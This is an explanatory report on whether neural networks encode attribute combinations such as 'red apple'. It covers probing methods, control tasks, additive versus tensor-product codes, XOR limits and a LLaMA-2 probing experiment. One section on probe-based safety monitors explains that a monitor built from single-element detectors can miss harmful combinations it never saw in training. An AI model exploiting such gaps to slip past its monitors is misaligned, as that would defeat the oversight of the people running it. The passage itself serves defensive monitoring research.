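# Do Neural Networks Encode "Red Apple" or Only "Red" and "Apple"? Combinations, Attributes and What Probes Can Tell

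## Representations, attributes and probes

A neural network turns a picture or a sentence into long lists of numbers. Researchers use probing to find out what those numbers contain. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the numbers. Suppose a probe on a vision model separates pictures of red apples from all other pictures with 99% accuracy. The model may have a representation specific to red apples. Or it may encode "red" and "apple" only as two separate facts, which the probe combines by adding up the evidence for each.

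Colour and object type are attributes, which are properties that can each take several values. "Red" and "apple" are attribute values, and "red apple" is a combination, which is a set of values that belong to one object. It is hard to tell whether a network encodes the combination or only its parts, because several different ways of encoding a red apple can produce the same probe score.

### Layers, tokens and the models in question

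A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one sets negative numbers to zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical length of these vectors at 3,000 to 8,000 coordinates for language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

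Most of the networks relevant here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and keeps one vector per token at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the others. In a language model, which learns to predict the next token of a text, a token is a word or part of a word. In a vision transformer, it is a small square patch of the image. Many vision transformers also add a summary token, which matches no patch and whose final vector represents the whole image. Anyone looking for "red apple" therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer, because the information might be in the vectors for the patches that show the apple but missing from the summary token's vector.

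This report refers repeatedly to two families of vision model, CLIP and DINO. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. Text can therefore serve as a ready-made image classifier. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that the text vector for "a photo of a cat" works as a linear probe for cats in CLIP's image vectors. DINO learns from images alone, so its training doesn't include the words "red" and "apple".

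### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction in the space of representations is a list of weights, one per coordinate. Multiplying each coordinate of a representation by its weight and adding the products gives a number that measures how far the representation extends along that direction. In a toy network with three coordinates, a red apple might have the vector (3, 1, 2) and a green apple (1, 3, 2). Along the direction (1, −1, 0), the red apple scores 2 and the green apple −2, so the direction separates the colours. The third coordinate, which is the same for both apples, has weight 0 and does not affect the scores.

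The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode features of their input as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a panel of sliders, one for each feature (such as "furriness"), which the network sets for each input.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version can't be refuted, because any feature found to lack a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature at a time, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data. *The Linear Representation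 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

Whether a probe succeeds can depend entirely on which feature it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues cite a small language model that researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy when the stones were labelled "mine" and "yours", but only 62–75% when the same stones were labelled "black" and "white". On their own, the lower scores would have looked like evidence against a linear code for the board. A failed probe for "red" might likewise mean only that the network divides up colours differently from the researcher.

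Even if the hypothesis holds for "red" and for "apple", "red apple" may or may not have a direction of its own.

### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe measures a representation along a direction. For a yes-or-no question, it computes w·h + b, where h is the representation, w is a list of weights that defines the direction, and b is a constant. The answer is yes if the result is above zero. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and the probe picks the class with the highest score. If the input has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for pooling them. For example, the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages its score over all the tokens of a text.

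To train a probe for "red", a researcher labels a set of pictures, runs them through the frozen network and saves the vectors from the chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to fit the probe's outputs to the labels as closely as possible, and the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on a separate set of test pictures. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses a fairly typical recipe, which follows DINOv2's. It rescales every coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, fits a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) for at most 1,000 iterations with a penalty on large weights, and counts how often the top-scoring class is right.

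For combinations, a probe's result depends heavily on how the researcher splits the data. A random split puts red apples in both the training and the test set. A stricter split keeps whole combinations out of the training set. For example, the researcher might train the probe for "red" on red cars and green apples, then test it on red apples. Red apple is then a held-out combination, because the training data includes each of its parts but not the combination itself. Uselis and colleagues test vision models this way, training probes on 10% of the possible combinations and testing them on others.

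Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common classes and 5.6% of the time with 18, the number of classes in the synthetic images from *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022). High accuracy can be misleading when some classes are more common than others. If one picture in a hundred shows a red apple, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time.

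A probe can score well above chance without relying on anything the network learned, because even a network with random weights produces vectors that preserve much of the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests this by comparing linear probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT whose weights are random. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but none beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin. When the task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, only the middle layers beat the random copies by a significant margin.

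*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an even smaller gap between trained and untrained networks. Probes for the drug-likeness of molecules scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-building network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could build good molecules, but the probe scores did not reflect this. A single randomly initialized network is an unreliable baseline, though. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain-wave recordings, scores from two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

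For the red apple, the untrained baseline would probably be high for colour, which is already in the pixel values, and lower for kind of object.

### Flexible probes and control tasks

Probes can also be nonlinear. Many researchers have used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one layer of nonlinear units between the representation and the answer. An MLP can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also work out an answer that the network never did. In the extreme case, this makes probing pointless, because the raw pixels of a photograph contain everything needed to recognise a red apple, and a large enough probe will learn to recognise one from them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a property that is computable from a representation from one that the representation encodes. A probe's capacity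 is how much it can compute or memorise by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the classic safeguard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag. If "dog" got the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

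| Probe and representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP also learned nearly 93% of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo sorts words by part of speech. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, reaching 71% on the random tags. A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on untrained layers, but its selectivity is far higher, which suggests that it relies less on recognising individual words.

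The MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural names. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up signs of "plural" and "proper name" separately and combined them. If they are right, the MLP produced the combination itself rather than finding it in ELMo's representations. A probe for "red apple" could likewise combine separate signs of "red" and "apple".

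*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. It argues that this makes the control unlike language and rewards probes that only memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on such a task, which made it look unselective, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. Still, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and a rival criterion largely favour the same probes. The practical advice has changed little since then. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and being cautious when an MLP succeeds but a linear probe fails.

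### What depends on the answer

Safety monitoring is now a common production use for probes, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). Harmful behaviour is often a combination of harmless parts. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a monitor that detects single elements of a language model's behaviour and combines them with rules. For instance, it counts creating content AND telling someone to click a link as phishing. Each training example isolates one element, because collecting examples of every combination would be impractical. This works only if the network represents an element in much the same way whatever accompanies it. The detector did recognise overlapping elements in their tests, but nothing guarantees that it always will. When Lovering and Pavlick trained probes to tell vertical, horizontal and ring-shaped layouts apart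 in only one context, such as smooth ovals, accuracy was above 99% on familiar combinations and around 75% on new ones. A monitor made of such probes could miss a dangerous combination even if it detects each part well elsewhere. Training one probe directly on the combination avoids that problem, but a probe for threats that demand money may be useless against threats that demand a password.

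## Four ways a vector can encode "red apple"

A network could add a vector for "red" to a vector for "apple". It could also give red apples a vector of their own, multiply the two attribute vectors, or attach a marker showing that "red" and "apple" belong together. In the formulas below, h(c, o) is the vector for an object of colour c and kind o. For simplicity, the vector encodes nothing else.

### Adding attribute vectors

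In an additive code, every colour has one vector u(c), every kind of object has one vector v(o), and the representation is their sum:

h(c, o) = u(c) + v(o)

A vector can encode "red apple" as the vector for "red" plus the vector for "apple", so "red" contributes the same numbers to a red apple as to a red pear. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the linear representation hypothesis in which the vector for "dogs jump" is the vector for "dogs" plus the vector for "jump".

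For a toy example, let red = (1, 0, 0), green = (−1, 0, 0), apple = (0, 1, 0) and pear = (0, −1, 0). A red apple is then at (1, 1, 0) and a green pear at (−1, −1, 0). Changing green to red adds (2, 0, 0), whatever the fruit. This is the defining property of an additive code:

h(red, apple) − h(green, apple) = h(red, pear) − h(green, pear)

Three of the four vectors therefore determine the fourth. Someone who had never seen the vector for a red apple could work it out as red pear + green apple − green pear, which is (1, −1, 0) + (−1, 1, 0) − (−1, −1, 0) = (1, 1, 0).

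Now suppose the network also uses the third coordinate, which holds half the product of two numbers, one for colour (+1 for red, −1 for green) and one for fruit (+1 for apple, −1 for pear). This product term is +0.5 for red apples and green pears, and −0.5 for red pears and green apples.

| Combination | Additive code | Additive code plus product term | Dedicated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
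| Red pear | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Green apple | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Green pear | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

With the product term, the same calculation predicts (1, 1, −1.5) for the red apple, but its actual vector is (1, 1, 0.5). No choice of attribute vectors gives the correct sums for all four combinations. The best-fitting sums have zero in the third coordinate, so they differ from each actual vector by 0.5 there. This difference is the interaction remainder.

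### One vector per combination

In a dedicated code, each combination has a vector w(c, o) of its own, which nobody could predict from the vectors for other red things or other apples:

h(c, o) = w(c, o)

The last column of the table shows the simplest case, with one coordinate per combination, but four random directions would also do.

"Red" has no vector in this code, yet a linear probe can detect it. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) give red apples and red pears a score of 1 and everything green a score of 0. The probe has memorised which combinations are red. A probe trained only on pears would have no basis for telling red apples from green ones.

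A dedicated code also needs a lot of vectors. With k attributes that have n values each, an additive code needs n·k vectors, while a dedicated code needs up to n^k, one for every combination that can occur. For five attributes with ten values each, an additive code needs 50 vectors and a dedicated code needs up to 100,000.

### Multiplying attribute vectors

A multiplicative code has one vector per attribute value, like an additive code, but combines them by multiplication:

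h(c, o) = u(c) ⊗ v(o)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of u(c) by every coordinate of v(o) and lists the results, so a vector with 3 coordinates and one with 4 give a product with 12. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed using tensor products to represent structures such as sentences in neural networks. His scheme pairs each element of a structure (a "filler", such as a word) with its position (a "role", such as subject), takes the tensor product of each pair, and adds up the products.

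Take red = (1, 0), green = (0, 1), apple = (1, 0) and pear = (0, 1). Then red ⊗ apple = (1·1, 1·0, 0·1, 0·0) = (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the red apple's vector in the dedicated column of the table. The other three combinations match that column too.

With the toy vectors from the additive example, green ⊗ pear is identical to red ⊗ apple, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding a constant coordinate to each vector fixes this. If red and apple are both (1, 1) and green and pear are both (1, −1), the tensor product contains a constant, the colour's sign, the fruit's sign and the product of the two signs. Dropping the constant and halving the last number gives the toy code with the product term, apart from the order of the coordinates. That code is therefore a tensor product followed by a linear transformation (each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones). McCoy and colleagues use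 this general form, plus a constant vector, to describe trained networks.

A multiplicative code needs only n·k attribute vectors, but the product of k vectors with d coordinates each has d^k coordinates. A representation with 4,096 coordinates can hold the full product of two 64-coordinate vectors, but for three attributes the vectors can have only 16 coordinates each. Networks could use fewer coordinates by compressing the product. McCoy and colleagues point out that the major alternatives to Smolensky's scheme, such as holographic reduced representations, all amount to a tensor product followed by a linear transformation.

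### Telling a rule from a list

A multiplicative code and a dedicated code can look exactly alike. Suppose the colour vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and so are the vectors for kinds. Then all their tensor products are linearly independent too, so each combination has a direction that the others can't reproduce. For any list of dedicated vectors, some linear transformation will also turn these products into that list. A good fit to familiar combinations therefore can't show that the network uses a multiplicative rule.

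The codes differ in how they represent new combinations. A network that has vectors for "blue" and "apple" and a rule for multiplying them can represent its first blue apple immediately. With a dedicated code, the network would need a new vector, which it couldn't work out from its vectors for blue pears and red apples.

McCoy and colleagues built a test on this difference. They fit a tensor-product model to a network's representations while withholding some pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and then check whether the model predicts representations that contain those pairs. On networks whose internal structure they already knew, the predictions carried over to new pairs only if the network had a systematic rule rather than treating each pair as a unit. An additive code would also pass, so success shows that the parts are reusable but not that the network multiplies them. Checking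 whether a change of colour always adds the same vector can distinguish an additive code from a multiplicative one.

A network whose vectors follow a rule can't necessarily use that rule to produce vectors for new words, either. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, an early language model that stores one vector per word in a lookup table. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" is supposed to give a result near "queen". But if the training text had never included "queen", training would not have moved that word's vector to the right place.

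The opposite mistake is to take a list of directions as evidence that the network has no rule. The researchers who probed the Othello-playing network used 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reached the same 99% accuracy with shared vectors for squares and states, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

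### Marking what belongs together

A binding signal leaves the attribute vectors alone and adds a label to each. Suppose a picture shows a red apple and a green pear, and the network keeps the four attribute values in separate vectors, perhaps at different tokens:

u(red) + t(1), v(apple) + t(1), u(green) + t(2), v(pear) + t(2)

The labels t(1) and t(2) carry no information about colour or fruit and could equally tie "blue" to "chair". "Red" goes with "apple" only because both have the label t(1). Swapping the labels on "red" and "green" would describe a green apple and a red pear. Nothing in these vectors is specific to red apples, which is the main difference from a multiplicative or dedicated code. A later part of the network has to compare the labels to match each colour with its fruit.

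This works only while the four vectors stay apart. If the network adds them all up, the total is the same whichever colour had which label. To pack everything into one vector, the network could multiply each attribute vector by its label:

(u(red) + v(apple)) ⊗ t(1) + (u(green) + v(pear)) ⊗ t(2)

This is also a tensor product, but it multiplies attributes by labels instead of by each other. Finding a tensor product in a network therefore doesn't show whether the network has anything specific to red apples, because that depends on what the network multiplies. If it multiplies "red" by a vector meaning "colour" and "apple" by a vector meaning "kind", and adds the results, the code is additive, because each attribute value still contributes one fixed vector.

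Smolensky describes a similar case with letters. Suppose a network multiplies the vector for each letter by a vector for its position, then adds up the results for the strings "ab" and "cd". The total is the same as for "ad" and "cb". The totals differ if the network instead multiplies the vector for "a" by one meaning "followed by b", and the vector for "c" by one meaning "followed by d".

### "Factorised" and "entangled"

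Researchers often call a representation factorised or entangled without giving a formula. In the strict sense, a representation is factorised if it is additive, so that changing the colour changes the vector in the same way for every object. It is entangled if the change depends on the object. By this standard, the toy code with the product term is slightly entangled, and a dedicated code is completely entangled.

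"Factorised" can also describe, more loosely, any code built from reusable attribute vectors. A tensor product is factorised in this sense, although it isn't additive. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg use the word this way when they split the Othello network's board representation into squares and states.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) apply the idea of entanglement to a network's weights. They look for a part of the network that performs one subtask, such as checking whether one shape is inside another, and disable it. If the network can still perform a different subtask, such as checking whether the shapes touch, the two subtasks are separate. If disabling the part impairs both equally, they are entangled. Subtasks can be entangled in the weights but not in the representations, or the reverse, so a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

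### Information and format

For a single object, the additive code already contains all the information about the combination. In the toy example, the first coordinate gives the colour and the second gives the fruit, and one can calculate the product term from them. Whether a network "really" represents red apples is then a question of format, meaning which properties a simple readout can get from the vector without further processing.

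Format still matters, because later layers and probes are limited in what they can compute from a vector. A linear readout can pick out red apples from the additive code by adding the first two coordinates and checking whether the total exceeds 1. It can't select both red apples and green pears while excluding the other combinations, because that requires the product term.

With several objects, the information about which color belongs to which object can be lost. If a network adds up the additive vectors for a red apple and a green pear, the total is (0, 0, 0), the same as for a green apple and a red pear. No probe, however flexible, can tell the two pairs apart from that total. With the product term, the totals are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so the term is essential here even though it can be redundant for a single object.

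### Why thought might need reusable parts

The dispute over these codes is older than modern neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units. Their main argument is that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised English from a phrase book might well understand only one of these sentences, because one can learn any phrase without the others. The best explanation of systematicity, they argue, is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements.

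They make a related argument from inference. Anything that is a brown cow is brown and a cow, and the same pattern holds for red squares and countless other combinations. This makes sense if "brown" is a part of "brown cow" and means the same thing there as elsewhere. They mean "part" literally, in the way that the written expression "A&B" contains the symbol "A". A network unit that a researcher has labelled "A&B" may activate another unit labelled "A", but it doesn't contain that unit.

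Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered giving a network features such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object". "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John as the lover of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the network would need roughly as many features as there are sentences. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

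These objections are most damaging to dedicated codes. An additive code handles the brown cow well, since "brown" contributes the same vector to every brown thing. But it can't distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", because both contain the same words.

Smolensky developed the tensor product partly in response. It uses the same vector for "John" in every role, and a procedure called unbinding recovers that vector. For example, red ⊗ apple + green ⊗ pear can be written as a table with colours as rows and fruits as columns. With the two-coordinate vectors from earlier, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). To find the apple's colour, we multiply each row by the vector for "apple", entry by entry, and add up the results within each row. This gives (1, 0), which is "red". For a green apple and a red pear, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and we get (0, 1), which is "green". Smolensky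 proved that unbinding can be exact if each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent. A simpler version, which unbinds with the role vectors themselves, mixes in some of the wrong filler whenever two role vectors overlap.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered such proposals. They agreed that a network could implement a symbol system, but thought that such a network would explain the mind's hardware and leave their theory of thought intact. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionism must either fail to explain systematicity or stop being an alternative to a language of thought. Connectionists claimed that several models, including Smolensky's, escaped this dilemma, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they did.

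Much of the disagreement was about whether parts stay the same in every context. Smolensky had suggested that "coffee" gets a somewhat different representation in "can with coffee" than in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that reasoning needs constant meanings. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. The toy code with the product term falls between these positions because "red" contributes mostly the same numbers everywhere, plus a small amount that depends on the fruit. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, defend a similar middle view, in which networks approximate symbol structures without matching them exactly.

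### Why a brain might mix attributes

Neuroscience offers an argument for codes that are not purely additive. Some neurons respond to mixtures of variables, such as a stimulus and the current task. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to a combination isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. The toy code's third coordinate behaves like such a neuron. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes the "grandmother cell", which responds to a single combination of features, as another form of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

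In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argue that this kind of mixing lets a simple readout compute many more functions. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The neurons' responses varied along many independent dimensions, and the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixing is useful, but doesn't prove that losing it caused the mistakes.

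In the toy example, a linear readout of the additive code can produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort the four combinations into "yes" and "no". Adding the product term makes all 16 possible. The gap grows quickly with more attributes. With three attributes of two values each, a linear readout of an additive code can produce 104 of the 256 sortings, while a code with eight independent vectors allows all of them.

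Mixing may also protect against noise. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue that it helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. In the toy code, the product term increases the distance between a red apple and a green apple from 2 to about 2.24. Scaling up the additive vectors to the same length as the mixed ones would increase it only to about 2.12.

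It is less certain how much the brain relies on this. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compares part of the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, another area involved in cognitive tasks. It reports limited nonlinear selectivity in both, though more in the prefrontal area.

Mixing also makes it harder for a readout to generalise to new combinations. Suppose a colour probe is trained only on pears, and its weights are the red pear's vector minus the green pear's. In the toy code with the product term, these weights are (2, 0, −1). The probe scores the red and green pears at 2.5 and −2.5, and the red and green apples at 1.5 and −1.5. It still classifies the apples correctly, but by a smaller margin. If the third coordinate had a magnitude above 1 instead of 0.5, a probe trained this way would label every red apple green and every green apple red.

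## What a successful probe for a combination shows

A linear probe that picks out red apples seems to show that the network encodes the combination. The argument runs as follows:

1. A linear probe separates red apples from everything else in new pictures.
2. A linear probe can't work anything out for itself, because it only measures a representation along a direction.
3. The network must therefore have worked out "red apple" and stored the answer along that direction.

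Step 2 is wrong because a linear probe can combine two attributes by adding up weighted coordinates and comparing the total with a threshold. In the additive toy code, the colour and fruit coordinates add up to 2 for a red apple, 0 for a red pear or a green apple, and −2 for a green pear, so a threshold of 1 separates red apples from the rest.

The probe's direction, (1, 1, 0), is the sum of the directions for "red" and "apple". With a threshold of −1 instead of 1, a probe using the same direction detects anything that is red or an apple. The representation is the same in both cases, so the difference between AND and OR comes entirely from the probe's threshold.

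### Combinations in a purely additive code

The same trick works with thousands of features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give each of m yes-or-no features a random direction and represent an input as the sum of the directions of its k active features. This code is additive by construction. To detect a pair of features, a probe adds their two directions and uses a threshold of 1.5, because the score is about 2 if both are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is. The other active features add noise, which shrinks as the number of coordinates grows. Li and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very large codes, the probes for all possible pairs are right at once if the code has more than about

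4k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))²

coordinates. For 100,000 features with 20 active at a time, the formula gives roughly 4,200 coordinates, a normal size for a language model's representation. Those coordinates would make about five billion ANDs readable, without the network having computed any of them.

An additive code doesn't guarantee a perfect AND probe, though. The toy code has only four possible vectors, but suppose its first two coordinates could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Things count as red if the first coordinate is above 0.5, and as apples if the second is. Linear probes can read each attribute perfectly, but the red apples fill one quarter of a square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest. The best diagonal line classifies about 92% of cases correctly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes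 a related result by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues: in some cases where two features are only weakly readable, no further MLP layer can make their AND linearly readable.

### Why an additive code can't provide XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", means "exactly one of the two". For "red" and "apple", it is true for green apples and red pears, and false for red apples and green pears. In an additive code, a linear probe's score is itself a sum, with one term for the colour, one for the kind of object and a constant:

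score(c, o) = w·u(c) + w·v(o) + b

The scores for a red apple and a green pear together contain each colour term once, each fruit term once and the constant twice. So do the scores for a green apple and a red pear. Therefore

score(red apple) + score(green pear) = score(green apple) + score(red pear)

A perfect XOR probe would have to give positive scores to the green apple and the red pear, making the right-hand side positive. It would also have to give scores of zero or less to the red apple and the green pear, making the left-hand side zero or less. These can't both be true, so every linear probe gets at least one of the four combinations wrong.

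The rule "anything but a red apple" gets three of the four combinations right and fails only on green pears. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75% if the four combinations are equally common, and otherwise 100% minus the share of the rarest one. If only a tenth of the pictures show green pears, an XOR probe that reaches 85% proves nothing, because this rule already reaches 90%.

Random variation among pictures of the same combination doesn't raise the 75% limit, as long as the variation is the same for all four combinations. If it differs, a probe can score above 75% on the individual vectors even when the average vectors are additive.

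*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) presents XOR as the simplest case of the limits that Minsky and Papert found in single-layer networks, and high dimensionality as the way to overcome them. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier can sort a set of points in almost any way if the space has enough dimensions. But extra dimensions alone don't help with an additive code, because its four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, which lies in a plane however many dimensions the space has. They help only if the network uses them to represent the combinations non-additively.

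Cover's theorem also explains why only accuracy on new examples counts. A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels for those examples perfectly, even the labels of an XOR that the representation doesn't make readable.

The probe also has to be linear. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) ranks probes by the degree of the polynomial they compute, with linear probes at degree 1. A degree-2 probe can multiply two coordinates, so it finds XOR in the additive toy code by multiplying colour by fruit. Its success therefore doesn't show that the representation has an interaction remainder. In Pythia language models of several sizes, Lee and Kondor found that a simple degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC (a measure of how well a probe's scores separate two classes) on a task about agreement between tokens.

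### More than two values per attribute

With n colours and m kinds of object, a probe assigns a score to each of n·m combinations. In an additive code, one row and one column of this table determine the rest, which leaves n + m − 1 numbers to choose freely. The remaining

nm − (n + m − 1) = (n − 1)(m − 1)

dimensions form the interaction space, which contains everything that an additive code can't express. Ten colours and 20 kinds make 200 combinations, of which additive scores cover 29 dimensions and interactions the other 171.

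With two colours and two kinds, the interaction space has only one dimension, so coordinates for "red AND apple", "red OR apple" and XOR differ only in size and sign once their additive parts are removed. Adding any one of them to an additive code makes XOR readable. For example, if "red" and "apple" are each 1 or 0, then XOR = red + apple − 2·(red AND apple).

A linear probe cannot answer a yes-or-no question about combinations from an additive code if the answers for some two colours and two kinds form an XOR pattern. For example, the answer to "Does this fruit have its usual colour?" is yes for red strawberries and yellow bananas, but no for yellow strawberries and red bananas. If all the colour and kind vectors together are linearly independent, a linear probe can answer every such question that has no XOR pattern.

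If the representations of an attribute's values aren't independent, a linear probe can fail to read even a single value. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large as −1, 0 and 1 along one direction. A linear probe can find the small or the large objects but not the medium ones, because any threshold that includes "medium" also includes one of its neighbours. A probe for "medium apple" would then fail even though the network encodes both size and kind. Values arranged in a circle don't have this problem, since a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Linear probes can also understate the structure in real networks. Lee and colleagues cite a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

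### XOR in LLaMA-2

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks looked for XOR in a language model, hoping to prove Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrong. They had been discussing contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a language model's representation of truth without labelled examples. CCS runs each statement through the model twice, once with "true" added and once with "false", and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite answers. When Shah and his colleagues added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to each prompt, CCS could detect that word instead of the truth.

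This was puzzling because both versions of a prompt contain the same irrelevant word, so a probe for "banana" gives them the same answer, while a probe for "banana XOR true" gives them opposite answers. CCS also subtracts the average vector of each version, which removes the difference between "true" and "false" but leaves the XOR intact. Shah concluded that the model encodes the XOR linearly, and guessed that models often encode XORs this way, though not for every pair of features. Marks thought the XOR was useless and could see no reason for a model to encode it.

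Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on about 3,000 statements about cities, half of them negated, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". This gave three features:

- has_alice: whether the statement begins with "Alice:"
- has_not: whether it contains "not"
- label: whether it is true

Marks took the 5,120-coordinate vector of the final full stop at layer 14, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes for XORs of these features were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, even for has_alice XOR has_not, which has no obvious use in predicting text. Marks then subtracted the negated statements' average vector from each of their vectors, and did the same for the unnegated statements. Linear probes could no longer detect has_not, but they could still detect its XORs with has_alice and label.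 XOR probes also succeeded when the name came at the end, and on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

The XORs were much less prominent than the features themselves. Marks looked at the vectors' principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, ordered from most to least. The first component separated statements with "not" from those without it, and the third separated Alice from Bob. The XOR of these two features only began to appear at about the sixth component.

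As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. Probes could still detect has_alice and has_not, because the shuffled network gave each word its own vector. But the probe for their XOR didn't beat 75% accuracy, the limit for an additive code. This suggested that the XOR in the real model came from training.

The control was weaker than it looked. Some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%, which shouldn't happen on a fair test. Commenters traced the problem to the random split of a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If most of the true ones land in the training set, most of the false ones land in the test set, and a probe that has learned to associate India with truth does worse than chance. The XOR task had a stronger version of this flaw. Each statement and its negation had the same name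 in front, so they always had opposite values of has_alice XOR has_not. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that memorised cities would tend to get the second one wrong. Because the flaw lowers scores, it can't explain the near-perfect scores on the real model, but it may have lowered the shuffled network's scores.

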